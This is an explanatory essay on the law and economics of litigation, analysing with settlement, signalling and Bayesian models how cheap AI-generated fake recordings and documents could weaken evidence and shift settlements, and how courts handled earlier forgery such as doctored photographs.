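# How cheap AI fabrication changes incentives in litigation and settlement

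## How disputes settle and what evidence contributes

The economics of litigation studies how people decide whether to sue, whether to settle and how much to spend on a trial. Generative AI has given the field a new problem, because anyone can now rent software that produces realistic recordings, photographs and documents of things that never happened, and either side of a dispute can pass them off as real. Fabricated evidence here means an item that someone makes or alters to show something that did not happen and then offers as genuine.

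Courts have long had ways of dealing with forgery, but AI has made it cheaper. Some lawyers and economists expect recordings to lose their value as proof. Others expect judges and juries to adjust, as they have to earlier kinds of forgery, and some want new rules on who has to show that an item is genuine. Judging between these positions requires some theory of settlement and proof, most of which is decades older than the technology. This section begins with settlement because much of the effect of evidence is on negotiations in disputes that never reach a courtroom.

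### How often disputes settle

Trials are rare, at least in the American federal courts. U.S. Courts' *Table C-4* lists 407,379 civil cases that ended in the year to 30 September 2025, of which 1,681, or 0.4%, reached trial. Without one category of personal-injury claims, which accounts for 162,125 of the cases, the share is still only about 0.6%. In 1990, 4.3% of civil cases reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*.

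Judges throw out many cases before trial, transfer some to other courts and decide others by default when the defendant never answers, so a case that avoids trial has not necessarily settled. *Settlement as Construct* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, 2024) traces the 95% settlement rate that has circulated for years to studies that subtracted trials from filings and counted the remainder as settlements. Alexander and colleagues trained a language model to read the docket sheets (the court's running log of each case) of 346,916 federal cases from 2016 and 2017. In about 57%, they found signs that the parties had resolved all or part of the dispute themselves. When they counted only entries with clear marks of mutual agreement, the share fell to about 30%, which almost certainly misses some settlements.

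Settlement rates also vary widely by type of case. *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (Eisenberg and Lanvers, 2009) estimated an overall rate of 66.9% for two federal districts, ranging from 27.3% for suits over constitutional violations in one district to 87.2% for injury and other tort cases in the other. Outside the United States, rates are often much lower, at 20% or less. All these figures leave out disputes resolved before anyone files a suit, such as those settled by a phone call between two insurers. The share of all disputes that settle is therefore probably higher, though nobody has a good count.

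### The settlement range

Parties negotiating a settlement consider how they would fare at trial. *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981) gives the standard account. Let p be the chance that the plaintiff (the party suing) wins, and J the award if the plaintiff wins. Each side pays its own trial costs, cP for the plaintiff and cD for the defendant, as is usual in the United States.

On average the plaintiff comes away from trial with pJ − cP, so any payment above that amount beats going to trial. The defendant expects a trial to cost pJ + cD, so any payment below that amount beats it too. Both sides therefore prefer every payment in this range:

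pJ − cP  ≤  settlement  ≤  pJ + cD

The width of the settlement range equals the parties' combined trial costs. The award only moves money between the parties, while trial costs are a joint loss that they avoid by settling.

Suppose a trial over $100,000 would cost each side $20,000, and the plaintiff has an even chance of winning. The plaintiff expects to gain $50,000 less $20,000 in costs, and will accept any settlement above $30,000. The defendant expects to lose $50,000 plus $20,000 in costs, and will pay up to $70,000 to settle.

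Shavell leaves the exact payment within the range to bargaining power and skill. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, uses the common assumption that the parties split the savings evenly, which gives a payment of pJ + ½(cD − cP). A party with lower trial costs therefore gets a better settlement. In the $100,000 dispute, the payment is $50,000, but it would be $60,000 if the defendant's trial costs were $40,000 and the plaintiff's still $20,000.

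The derivation assumes that the parties care only about money and are risk neutral, meaning that they value a sure $50,000 and an even chance of $100,000 equally. A plaintiff for whom $100,000 is a life-changing sum would probably settle for less than $30,000 to avoid the gamble. The derivation also assumes that the plaintiff is willing to go to trial if talks fail, which requires pJ to be at least cP. In the $100,000 dispute, a plaintiff whose chance is below 0.2 would lose money by going to trial, and a defendant who knows this has little reason to pay. Most models assume the threat of trial is credible, as Daughety and Reinganum (2014) point out in their survey, *Settlement and Trial*.

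### Why bargaining sometimes fails

Under these assumptions nobody would go to trial, because trials always cost something, so the range always exists. Economists' two standard explanations for the trials that do happen are that the sides disagree about p, or that one side knows something the other does not.

Start with disagreement. Let pP be the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, and pD the defendant's estimate of the same thing. The least the plaintiff will take is now pP × J − cP, and the most the defendant will pay is pD × J + cD. No payment satisfies both when

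(pP − pD) × J  >  cP + cD

In the $100,000 dispute, where a trial would cost each side $20,000, the parties go to trial only if the plaintiff rates its chance of winning more than 0.4 higher than the defendant does. If the plaintiff puts the chance at 0.7 and the defendant at 0.4, they can still settle for between $50,000 and $60,000. If the plaintiff puts it at 0.8 and the defendant at 0.3, the plaintiff wants at least $60,000, the defendant will pay at most $50,000, and they go to trial. Disagreement prevents settlement only when both sides are optimistic about their own case, since two pessimistic sides settle easily.

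Shavell showed that trials become more likely under the British rule, under which the loser pays both sides' costs, when the parties agree on the judgment, J, and disagree only about the plaintiff's chance of winning, p. Each optimistic side expects the other to pay the costs, so settling seems to save less. In the $100,000 dispute, a gap of about 0.29 between their estimates of p would then be enough for a trial.

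Why would two well-advised parties disagree so much? Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, built a model of this. They place every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. Beyond a cutoff the plaintiff wins, and short of it the defendant does. Neither side can see exactly where the dispute lies, and each estimates its position with some random error. Far from the cutoff, the errors hardly matter, since both sides can see who will win. Near it, the same errors produce very different forecasts. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, put numbers on this. Suppose the defendant's reading of the facts is one standard deviation more favourable to the defence than the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's reading falls right on the cutoff, the two estimates of p differ by 34 percentage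 points. If it falls two standard deviations short, they differ by about 2. (In the $100,000 dispute even 34 points would not cause a trial, because costs are so high relative to the award.)

Close cases are therefore the ones that go to trial, so tried cases are not a representative sample of disputes. That claim has held up much better than Priest and Klein's other prediction, that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of tried cases. Later research has supported that one only modestly. Klerman and Lee highlight a study by Studdert and Mello, who had experts review settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Claims in which the experts found a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims in which they found none. Counting fakes in published judgments has the same problem, and probably a worse one, because the judgments come from the small, unusual set of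 disputes that did not settle. They omit any fake that won its maker a good settlement.

The other explanation is private information. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) models a defendant who knows how strong the case is and a plaintiff who does not. Suppose that in the $100,000 dispute the defendant knows whether the chance of losing is 0.75 or 0.25, while the plaintiff knows only that the two are equally likely. A defendant at 0.25 will pay up to $45,000, and one at 0.75 up to $95,000. If the plaintiff demands $45,000, every defendant pays. If the plaintiff demands $95,000, only the defendants at 0.75 pay, and the plaintiff nets an average of $5,000 at trial against the others. The higher demand yields $50,000 on average, so the plaintiff makes it. Half of these disputes then go to trial, even though settling for any amount between $5,000 and $45,000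 would have left both parties better off.

Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *Settlement, Litigation, and the Allocation of Litigation Costs*, model a dispute in which only the plaintiff knows the true damages. The plaintiff makes a demand, and the defendant has to infer the damages from it. If defendants paid whatever plaintiffs asked, a plaintiff with $40,000 of losses would ask for as much as one with $100,000. Defendants therefore refuse larger demands more often, just often enough that plaintiffs gain nothing by exaggerating. When trial costs total $40,000, each extra $40,000 in the demand cuts the chance of acceptance to about 37% of what it was. Plaintiffs with severe, real losses end up at trial more often than those with small losses, because in this model only a trial can prove their losses.

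Evidence that both sides can inspect beforehand helps with either problem by bringing their estimates of p closer together and turning private knowledge into shared knowledge. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Sobel in which discovery, the compulsory exchange of information, makes the defendant reveal private information partway through the bargaining. In that model, discovery always made trial less likely and left plaintiffs better off and defendants worse off.

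This works only if the other side can believe what it is shown. Most settlement models avoid the difficulty by assuming that the court will learn perfectly at trial whatever one party hid during bargaining. Daughety and Reinganum call this an "omniscient" court and note that models in which the court can be wrong are rarer. The assumption was reasonable for studying bargaining, but fabrication undermines it, because a fact-finder (the judge, jury, arbitrator or platform employee who decides what happened) who cannot tell a fake recording from a real one does not learn the truth at trial. Parties who foresee this will bargain over what the fact-finder is likely to believe.

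### What a recording is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new information. It describes how a fact-finder can learn from evidence without being certain of it. The prior is the probability the fact-finder gives a claim before seeing the disputed evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more often an item of evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. The fact-finder's revised odds are the prior, written as odds, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

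Suppose the $100,000 dispute has a prior of 0.5, and 90% of claimants with a true claim can show a recording that supports it. Suppose 10% of claimants with a false claim can too, perhaps because a clip misleads out of context or because someone made the effort to forge one. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9, so the recording moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 and p from 0.5 to 0.9.

Counting claimants makes the same result easier to see. Of 100 claimants, 50 have true claims, and 45 of those can show a recording. The other 50 have false claims, and 5 of those can show one. So 45 of the 50 recordings support a true claim. Only 5 of the 50 claimants without a recording have a true claim, so the absence of a recording is also evidence and lowers p to 0.1.

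Two features of the rule matter a great deal once fakes are cheap. First, the effect of a recording depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.2, the same recording would raise p only to about 0.69. Second, the effect depends as much on the share of false claimants who can show a recording (10%) as on the share of true claimants who can (90%). If 90% of false claimants could show one too, the ratio would be 1 and the recording would carry no information, however clear the sound. The share of false claimants with a recording stays low largely because faking one takes money or skill, which makes a recording what economists call a costly signal.

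Putting the new values of p into the settlement range shows how much money rides on the recording.

| $100,000 dispute | p | Least the plaintiff accepts | Most the defendant pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either side knows whether a recording exists | 0.5 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| The plaintiff has a recording | 0.9 | $70,000 | $110,000 |
| The plaintiff has no recording | 0.1 | −$10,000 | $30,000 |

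The negative figure means that a trial would, on average, cost the plaintiff more than it would bring in. Such a plaintiff cannot credibly threaten to sue and may well get nothing. With a recording and an even split of the savings, the same plaintiff gets $90,000. A recording is worth even more where the loser pays both sides' costs, because it also changes who is likely to pay them. The range with a recording then becomes $86,000 to $126,000.

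The table simplifies by treating the fact-finder's belief as the plaintiff's chance of winning. Under the ordinary civil rule, a plaintiff wins if the judge is 90% sure that the claim is true, so strictly p should rise to 1 and the range to between $80,000 and $120,000. The simplification is tolerable because parties who bargain months before a trial do not know exactly how the fact-finder will see the recording, so their forecasts will usually fall short of certainty. It also gives the right starting point, because half of all claimants in the example have a recording and, before anyone knows which ones, the chance of winning is 0.5 by either method.

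Courts also have rules about who must show what. The party offering an item of evidence, called the proponent, must first authenticate it by showing that it is what the proponent says it is. In American federal courts, the proponent needs only enough support for a reasonable juror to find the item genuine, and testimony from somebody who was present will often do. The opposing party, or opponent, can still tell the jury that the item is fake, so a recording can pass authentication and still persuade nobody. The burden of proof is a separate rule that determines which side loses if the fact-finder is not persuaded. In a civil case the plaintiff usually bears it and must show that the claim is more likely true than not, so the defendant wins if the probability is exactly 0.5. This standard is called the preponderance of the evidence, or the balance of probabilities in England. Criminal prosecutors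 must meet the much stricter standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Consumer AI tools can now fabricate most of the evidence that an ordinary litigant would bring to court. *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* (February 2026), by the nonprofit CivAI with the National Center for State Courts, reports that anyone with "an inexpensive monthly subscription" to a common AI service can fake a video of a witness in moments, and more convincingly than the one a California judge had caught. Its illustrations include a fake group-chat screenshot made with a popular consumer model. Siwei Lyu, writing for the University at Buffalo (2026), says a few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice with natural rhythm, pauses and breathing. Prices are less certain. Surfshark, which sells privacy software and so has some interest in alarming people, estimates that a minute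 of cloned speech costs $0.01 to $0.20 and a minute of fake video as little as a few dollars, down from $300 to $20,000 before the current tools. At those rates, faking two minutes of a phone call would cost at most 40 cents, in a dispute where a trial costs each side $20,000.

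## The argument that cheap fabrication makes evidence uninformative

The argument that recordings will lose their value as proof is, if anything, stronger when judges and juries are shrewd than when they are gullible. A judge who knows that anyone can make a convincing fake has good reason to disregard even a real recording. The argument rests on a theory of why evidence persuades people.

### Evidence as a costly signal

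Courts get most of their evidence from people who stand to gain from it. Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, used the economics of signalling to explain how courts can still learn from such evidence. A university degree can show an employer that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able students find degrees easier to earn. Similarly, evidence can inform a court when it costs less to present if the claim is true than if it is false. The difference between these two costs is the cost gap.

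In Sanchirico's example, a regulator wants firms to follow a rule that costs each of them $100,000. The regulator relies entirely on what firms present at a hearing, and fines a firm $130,000 if it fails to present a particular kind of evidence. That evidence costs $20,000 for a firm that has complied and $140,000 for one that has not, so compliant firms present it and non-compliant firms pay the fine. The regulator therefore learns who complied, and complying saves a firm $110,000 at the hearing, more than the $100,000 it costs to comply.

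Now suppose the evidence costs every firm $50. All firms present it, so the hearing reveals nothing. If it costs every firm $1,000,000, nobody presents it and everybody pays the fine. In both cases, no firm has a reason to comply. Evidence that costs every firm the same does not separate compliant firms from noncompliant ones, whether it is cheap or expensive.

The gap also has to be large enough for the stakes. If the regulator raises the fine to $150,000, even non-compliant firms will spend $140,000 on evidence to avoid it, so every firm presents the same evidence and the regulator cannot tell them apart. Firms still comply, because complying saves them $120,000 in evidence costs. Cheaper forgery has the same effect as a higher fine. If the fine stays at $130,000 but the non-compliant firm's evidence cost falls below that, the regulator learns nothing from the hearing. If the cost falls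 below $120,000, faking the evidence is cheaper than obeying the rule, and firms stop complying as well.

An earlier article, *Games, Information, and Evidence Production* (Sanchirico 2000), applied the idea to the kinds of evidence courts rely on. Three unrelated eyewitnesses who agree under cross-examination are persuasive because people who saw the same event agree without effort, while false witnesses need coaching and want money for the risk. The same reasoning applies to recordings and documents. "Any document can be forged, any photo can be doctored," Sanchirico wrote, so a court has to weigh the cost of forgery against what the party stands to gain, and consider how likely it is that a genuine item would exist. A recording does badly on that test when two minutes of cloned speech costs 40 cents and the dispute is over $100,000.

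Sanchirico argues that punishing perjury doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to prove the perjury with evidence in another hearing, where the same problem arises. A fake that nobody could detect in the first trial will be just as hard to detect in the second.

### When every claimant has a recording

Suppose fakes become free and undetectable in the $100,000 dispute, where 90% of true claimants and 10% of false ones already have a recording. Every claimant without a recording makes one, so all claimants, true or false, can show one. The likelihood ratio, which was 9, falls to 1, and p returns to the prior of 0.5, so the fact-finder learns nothing from hearing a recording.

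A true claimant with a real recording used to settle for $90,000 and now settles for $50,000, the midpoint of a range from $30,000 to $70,000. A false claimant without a recording, who could not credibly threaten to sue before, now also gets about $50,000.

Adding up 100 claimants gives a sense of where the money goes. Defendants used to pay $90,000 to each of the 50 claimants with a recording, or $4.5 million in all, and they now pay $5 million. True claimants as a group receive $2.5 million, down from about $4 million. False claimants receive the other $2.5 million, up from $450,000. (These figures hold the mix of claims fixed, although easy money would presumably attract more false ones.)

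The effect on conduct is at least as bad. A defendant who had done wrong used to face a recording 90% of the time, and so expected to pay $81,000. A defendant who was sued despite doing nothing wrong expected to pay $9,000. When fakes are free, both pay $50,000. Behaving well used to save a defendant $72,000 and now saves nothing, as in Sanchirico's example of the $50 evidence.

Most of the fall in p happens by the time half of the claimants without a recording fabricate one. The 45 true claimants and 5 false claimants who have recordings are then joined by 2.5 true claimants and 22.5 false ones with fabricated recordings. Of the 75 recordings, 47.5 support true claims, so p is about 0.63.

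| Share of claimants without a recording who fabricate one | Likelihood ratio | p with a recording | Midpoint settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.90 | $90,000 |
| One in ten | 4.8 | 0.83 | $82,700 |
| A quarter | 2.8 | 0.74 | $74,000 |
| Half | 1.7 | 0.63 | $63,300 |
| All | 1 | 0.50 | $50,000 |

When only one in ten fabricates, the likelihood ratio falls by almost half, to 4.8. Settlements fall more slowly, because evidence with that ratio is still quite persuasive.

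The collapse can also happen when fakes are not free. A claimant with no recording has p = 0.1 and gets nothing, so the gain from fabricating is the whole settlement in the last column, which is always at least $50,000. Suppose faking costs everyone the same, counting money, effort, conscience and fear of getting caught. If that cost is about $63,000, fabrication spreads until half of the claimants without a recording have made one. If it is below $50,000, fabrication spreads to all of them.

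Even in this strongest form, the argument has a weakness. Surfshark estimates that two minutes of fake video cost at most $40,000 even before the current tools, and forging a letter has always cost far less. If price were all that mattered, every claimant in a $100,000 dispute would have been faking evidence for decades. That didn't happen, so conscience, fear and lack of skill must have been the main deterrents. AI removes the need for skill, and for an accomplice who might talk. It probably weakens fear, at least where people believe that nobody can detect the fake. It has no obvious effect on conscience. How far down the table real disputes will go therefore depends mostly on how many people held back only because they didn't know how to make a fake, and nobody has measured that.

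### Why honest parties would fabricate too

Five of the 50 true claimants in the example have no recording, perhaps because the phone was in a pocket. Their claims stay worth nothing as fakes spread, because p without a recording is 0.1 in every row of the table where such claimants remain. A re-created recording of the conversation would bring them at least $50,000, and they may not feel dishonest making one, since the conversation did take place. It would still be fabricated evidence, because its wording would not exactly match what was said and the claimant would be offering it as the original.

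Defendants face similar pressure to fabricate. Suppose a plaintiff has a real recording, and the defendant answers with a fake of a later call in which the plaintiff drops the complaint. A fact-finder who still gives recordings their old weight multiplies the odds by 9 for the first and divides them by 9 for the second, which returns p to 0.5 and saves the defendant $40,000. An innocent defendant who faces a fake can save the same amount in the same way, and may have no other answer to it. If the fact-finder instead knows that either side can fake anything at no cost, both recordings have a likelihood ratio of 1 and p stays at 0.5. The true claimant ends up with $50,000 in both cases.

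Two independent recordings, each with a ratio of 9, used to multiply the odds by 81, but fakeable recordings each have a ratio of 1, so the odds stay the same however many the claimant adds. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes this point about scientific results and calls the fall of the ratio to 1 "denominator collapse". It adds that polishing a recording can make it more impressive but not better evidence, because information about an event enters a recording only when the microphone or camera picks it up. It proposes measuring how often convincing results appear when the thing they claim to show is absent. For a court, the equivalent would be the share of false claimants who can produce a convincing recording, which the example assumes.

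The argument applies only to the recording. A phone company's log of the call, or testimony from a witness who overheard it, is separate evidence that it took place, and cheap voice cloning alone does not lower that evidence's likelihood ratio.

### Lies that cost more as they grow

The collapse in the $100,000 dispute depends on assuming that a claimant either has a recording or doesn't, and that a fake costs the same whatever it shows. When bigger lies cost more than small ones, evidence can remain informative even though everybody distorts it.

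Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, consider a dispute over an amount, such as the damages a defendant owes. Both parties know the true figure, x, while the arbiter knows only how such figures are usually spread. A party who testifies names a figure and backs it with documents and witnesses, at a cost of

c + ½ × (distortion)²

Here c is the fixed cost of testifying, and the distortion is the distance between the figure the party names and x. Because the distortion is squared, a small lie adds almost nothing to the cost, and each further step from the truth adds more than the last. The arbiter knows all this and tries to award the true amount.

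Suppose only the plaintiff testifies, and the arbiter raises the award by $1 for every $1 the plaintiff adds to the claim (treating the units as dollars). The plaintiff keeps exaggerating until the next dollar of exaggeration would cost $1, which happens at a distortion of 1. The arbiter expects this, subtracts 1 and awards x. The plaintiff spends ½ on the lie and gains nothing from it, but has to tell it anyway because the arbiter would subtract 1 from an honest claim too.

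If both parties testify, the arbiter averages their figures. Each figure moves the award half as much, so each party distorts by only 0.5. The distortions run in opposite directions and cancel, so the average is x. They cost ⅛ each, or ¼ in total, which is half of what one party spends when testifying alone. Hearing the second party adds another fixed cost c, so hearing both is cheaper overall only if c is below ¼.

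Emons and Fluet keep the cost of falsifying fixed. Multiplying it by a factor κ, so that it becomes (κ/2) × (distortion)², lets us see what happens when it falls. Their model is the case κ = 1. Let w be the weight of a party's figure in the award, which is 1 for a party testifying alone and ½ when the arbiter averages two. The party exaggerates until another dollar of distortion costs as much as it adds to the award, so κ × distortion = w. The distortion is then w/κ, and each party spends w²/(2κ) on it.

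| Unit cost κ | Distortion, one party testifying | Total spent on it | Distortion by each of two parties | Total spent on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Cheaper falsification makes the parties spend more on it. When the unit cost falls to a tenth, the lies become ten times larger and total spending on them rises tenfold. The arbiter still works out x every time by making a larger correction.

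Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, reaches a similar conclusion about job applicants who buy AI help. When the tools make it easier for weaker applicants to imitate stronger ones, the stronger ones have to produce more to stand out. This extra effort can outweigh what the tools save, even if employers still identify the stronger applicants correctly. In other cases in the model, the two groups submit identical applications and employers learn nothing from them.

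The waste could lead an arbiter to stop hearing evidence. In Emons and Fluet's model, the arbiter counts the parties' spending as a loss alongside the harm from wrong awards, and can choose to hear nobody and award the average figure for disputes of that kind. Suppose the harm from awarding the average is 1 and c is 0.1. Hearing both parties costs 0.45 when κ is 1, so it is worth doing. Once κ falls below about 0.31, hearing them costs more than 1, and the arbiter does better to ignore evidence that would have revealed the truth.

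The result fails at κ = 0. Exaggerating by another dollar then costs nothing, so the parties always have a reason to exaggerate further. Their figures carry no information, and the arbiter relies on the prior alone. This is a discontinuity, because the figures are perfectly informative at any positive κ, however small.

This jump is a reason to examine the model's assumptions, several of which become doubtful well before κ reaches zero. Emons and Fluet assume that the arbiter knows how easily each party can falsify. An arbiter who hears one party and believes κ is 0.02 when it is really 0.01 subtracts 50 instead of 100, and so awards 50 too much. Averaging two parties' figures avoids this error only if both can falsify equally cheaply, because their distortions are then equal and opposite and cancel out whatever their size. The model also puts no upper limit on claims. If a contract caps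 damages at $100,000, plaintiffs with large losses all claim the maximum, and as falsifying gets cheaper, plaintiffs with smaller losses do the same.

AI most threatens the assumption that bigger lies cost more. Voice-cloning tools charge by the minute, so a fake recording of someone admitting to a $90,000 debt costs no more than one of them admitting to a $9,000 debt. The bigger lie still costs more when the liar also has to explain away other records, such as bank statements. Emons and Fluet's result is a fair guide in those cases, but the all-or-nothing example is closer to the truth when the recording is the only evidence.

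### Yes-or-no decisions

Many disputes depend on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a seller knew about a fault. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021), since retitled *Competition in Costly Talk*, models a decision of this kind. The decision-maker should choose one option if the strength of the plaintiff's case is above zero and the other if it is below. Two parties with opposed interests both know the strength, and each reports a figure for it. Telling the truth is free, and a lie costs more the further it is from the truth.

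Some lying always happens in this model. If neither party ever lied, the decision-maker would still have to side with one of them if their reports fell on opposite sides of zero. That party could then win a case it ought narrowly to lose by shading its report across the line, at almost no cost. Vaccari finds equilibria (sets of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone) in which the decision-maker always makes the right choice. But they require strange beliefs, such as concluding from two identical reports that both are probably false, and they disappear if what the decision-maker hears is even slightly noisy. In the equilibria that survive, each party lies only some of the time, and the decision-maker always learns the truth in lopsided cases and is least likely to learn it in close ones.

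Lower costs widen the band of cases in which the parties lie. In the symmetric version of the model, each party stands to gain S by winning, a lie costs k times the square of its size, and the decision-maker follows whichever report is more extreme. If the true strength is θ and the winning side reports it honestly, the losing side has to report at least −θ to prevail, a lie of size 2θ that costs 4kθ². The lie is worthwhile only if it costs less than S, so the band extends ½√(S/k) on either side of zero. If k falls to a hundredth of what it was, the band becomes ten times as wide. As k falls, cases that used to be clear gradually become contestable, especially when the stakes are high. At zero cost, the decision-maker may learn nothing from the parties and decide on the prior alone. Vaccari mentions deepfake videos as a technology that changes these costs, but leaves the analysis to future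 work.

The model also bears on an old debate about whether adversarial or inquisitorial procedure informs courts better. In adversarial systems, such as the American one, the parties gather and present the evidence, while in inquisitorial systems the judge does more of the investigating. Shin (1998) found that adversarial procedure always informs the court better when parties can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Vaccari shows that this no longer holds once they can falsify it at any finite cost, because a judge who is likely enough to obtain a precise enough signal independently will be better informed than one who relies on the parties. This shows only that such judges are possible, and a judge who investigates by collecting more recordings would have the same difficulty with fakes.

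Counting the parties' spending as well as accuracy makes the comparison less clear-cut. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2009) let the parties decide whether to testify and find that at most one does. If the true figure is close to what the arbiter would award without testimony, neither party testifies. Otherwise, the party it favours testifies and exaggerates. Having a judge decide who testifies is better when accuracy matters very little or a great deal, and letting the parties choose can be better in between. The model assumes that the parties cannot settle, so it does not show how either procedure would affect bargaining.

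### A signal that AI made cheap

None of these models uses data. The best measurements of AI reducing a signal's value come from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and of the site's own AI proposal-writer in April 2023. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18, and click records to estimate how long each applicant spent on the proposal.

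Before ChatGPT, a freelancer's well-fitted proposal was a good example of a costly signal. Applicants who spent longer wrote better-fitted proposals and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Although the average applicant spent only about a minute and a half, employers valued a proposal one standard deviation better than average as much as a $25.67 discount, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, that value had fallen to $14.85. Proposals no longer predicted whether the freelancer would do the job well, and among those written with the site's AI tool, the better-fitted ones had taken less time. By the same measure, the value employers placed on a freelancer's reputation score rose from about $28 to $46.

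The value of a good proposal therefore fell by about two-fifths. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In that market, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total gains to employers and workers fall by only 1%, partly because nobody spends time on proposals. The simulation uses pre-ChatGPT data, and proposals in the real market still carried some information in 2024.

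Other work on hiring is broadly consistent. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI help improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but didn't get them more interviews, and that it made letters less informative overall. But in the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026), applicants' access to AI can either reduce or increase an evaluator's mistakes.

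This evidence supports the core of the theory, since a signal that was informative because of a small cost gap lost much of its value within about eighteen months of the gap narrowing, and the people relying on it noticed. But disputes differ from hiring in two ways. A job proposal is mostly a display of effort, and writing one with AI is legal, while forging a recording means inventing an event and risking punishment, so fewer people will do it at any given price. Litigants also face an opponent who often knows what happened and has a strong reason to say so, whereas an employer reading a dozen proposals has nobody to point out which ones took little effort.

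Disputes look worse than hiring on Freelancer.com in one respect, because fact-finders get less feedback on their judgments. Employers on the site found out within days or weeks whether the person they had hired could do the work, so they had steady evidence about how far to trust proposals. A judge who believes a fake recording or dismisses a real one will usually never find out. Fact-finders could trust recordings too much, or too little, for years without anything in their ordinary work to correct them.

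## The argument that courts and juries will adjust without new rules

A judge who accepts a fake recording will rarely find out. People who expect courts to adjust think judges can manage without catching individual fakes if they have a fair idea of how common fakes are. Juries already treat witnesses this way, and witnesses have always been able to lie at no expense.

### How trust follows the difficulty of forgery

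Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, argues that fact-finders start from a base rate, an unspoken estimate of how often items of a given kind are genuine. The estimate depends on how common forgery is, which depends on how hard it is.

People accept banknotes without checking them because counterfeits are rare, and counterfeits are rare because notes have security features and governments pursue counterfeiters. Anyone can lie in oral testimony, so a sensible listener asks what the witness stands to gain and checks the account against other evidence, while the opposing lawyer cross-examines. Documents have moved from being trusted like banknotes to being tested like testimony. When printing equipment was expensive, a printed letterhead was harder to forge than a handwritten note. Cheap colour printing reversed that, and a handwritten note is now the better evidence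 of who wrote it.

Most recordings have been genuine because a good fake took software, expertise and time, and a bad one was easy to spot. Cheng expects the estimated share of genuine recordings to fall if anyone can make a passable fake. A recording would then carry about as much weight as the word of the person who presents it.

In the $100,000 dispute, if a quarter of the claimants without a recording fabricate one, a fifth of all recordings are fakes, and 74% of claimants with a recording have a true claim. A fact-finder who knows roughly how common fakes are can adjust to that 74% without being able to tell which recordings are fake.

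Like those who expect recordings to become worthless, Cheng accepts that images could lose all independent value if fakes became free and almost impossible to detect. But Cheng thinks courts would then rely on people who can vouch for a recording, and that existing rules let them do so, because courts once treated photographs that way.

### What courts did about photographs

Doctored photographs are nearly as old as photography. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) describes William Mumler, whose 1860s portraits seemed to show the sitters' dead relatives floating above them. Experienced photographers watched Mumler work and could not find the trick.

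Judges disagreed about how far to trust early photographs. In 1882 the Supreme Court of Georgia approved the use of a photograph of a victim's cut throat, reasoning that no witness could be more impartial than the sun. A year earlier, New York's highest court had compared photographs to painted portraits, which could help a jury if a witness confirmed the likeness.

The New York approach, known as "pictorial testimony", became the usual one. A witness swears that the picture fairly shows what the witness saw. The picture then only illustrates the testimony, as a diagram would, and in theory has no weight of its own. Cheng, drawing on the historian Jennifer Mnookin, gives several reasons for this odd arrangement. Judges feared that photographs would take over the jury's job, disliked evidence that needed no witness, and already had rules for diagrams.

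Cheng thinks the theory was backwards, since jurors often believed a witness because of the picture. Security cameras eventually made the theory unworkable. In a 1976 federal case, a bank's camera had started only after the staff were locked in the vault, so nobody could swear that the film matched what they had seen. The court instead accepted testimony about how the film was loaded, removed and developed. Under this "silent witness" theory, a recording is evidence in its own right if someone can show that a reliable process produced it.

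Cheap fakes could send courts back to the older theory that an image is nothing "except so far as it has a human being's credit to support it", as the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore wrote in 1904. Cheng, who quotes Wigmore, had regarded that view as an embarrassment, but it would be correct if undetectable fakes were widespread.

This history supports Cheng less clearly than it first appears to, because courts adapted to photographs by making rules. Judges developed both pictorial testimony and the silent witness theory for that purpose. Cheng's claim is therefore only that courts need no further rules, because they can rely on one theory or the other as forgery becomes easier or harder. The comparison is also limited because, for most of photography's history, a convincing fake took skill. Courts have experience with testimony that anyone could fabricate without skill or expense, but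 not with photographs like that.

### Judging a recording like a witness

Diamantis and colleagues build their argument on testimony. They start from the worst case, a "deepest fake" that costs nothing to make and that nobody can distinguish from a genuine recording by examining the recording itself. They expect detection tools to fail eventually, because developers can train the next generator to defeat each new detector. They also doubt cameras that certify their own files, since a forger can point such a camera at a screen playing a fake.

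Courts have always faced a similar problem with lying witnesses. Until 1215, English courts sometimes relied on God's judgment, for example by making the accused carry a hot iron and inspecting the burns three days later. Later courts refused to hear many of the people most likely to lie, including the parties to a civil case, their spouses and anyone else with a stake in the result. Legislatures began to repeal those bans in the 1840s, and juries now hear almost everybody, even though people can tell truth from lies only about 54% of the time.

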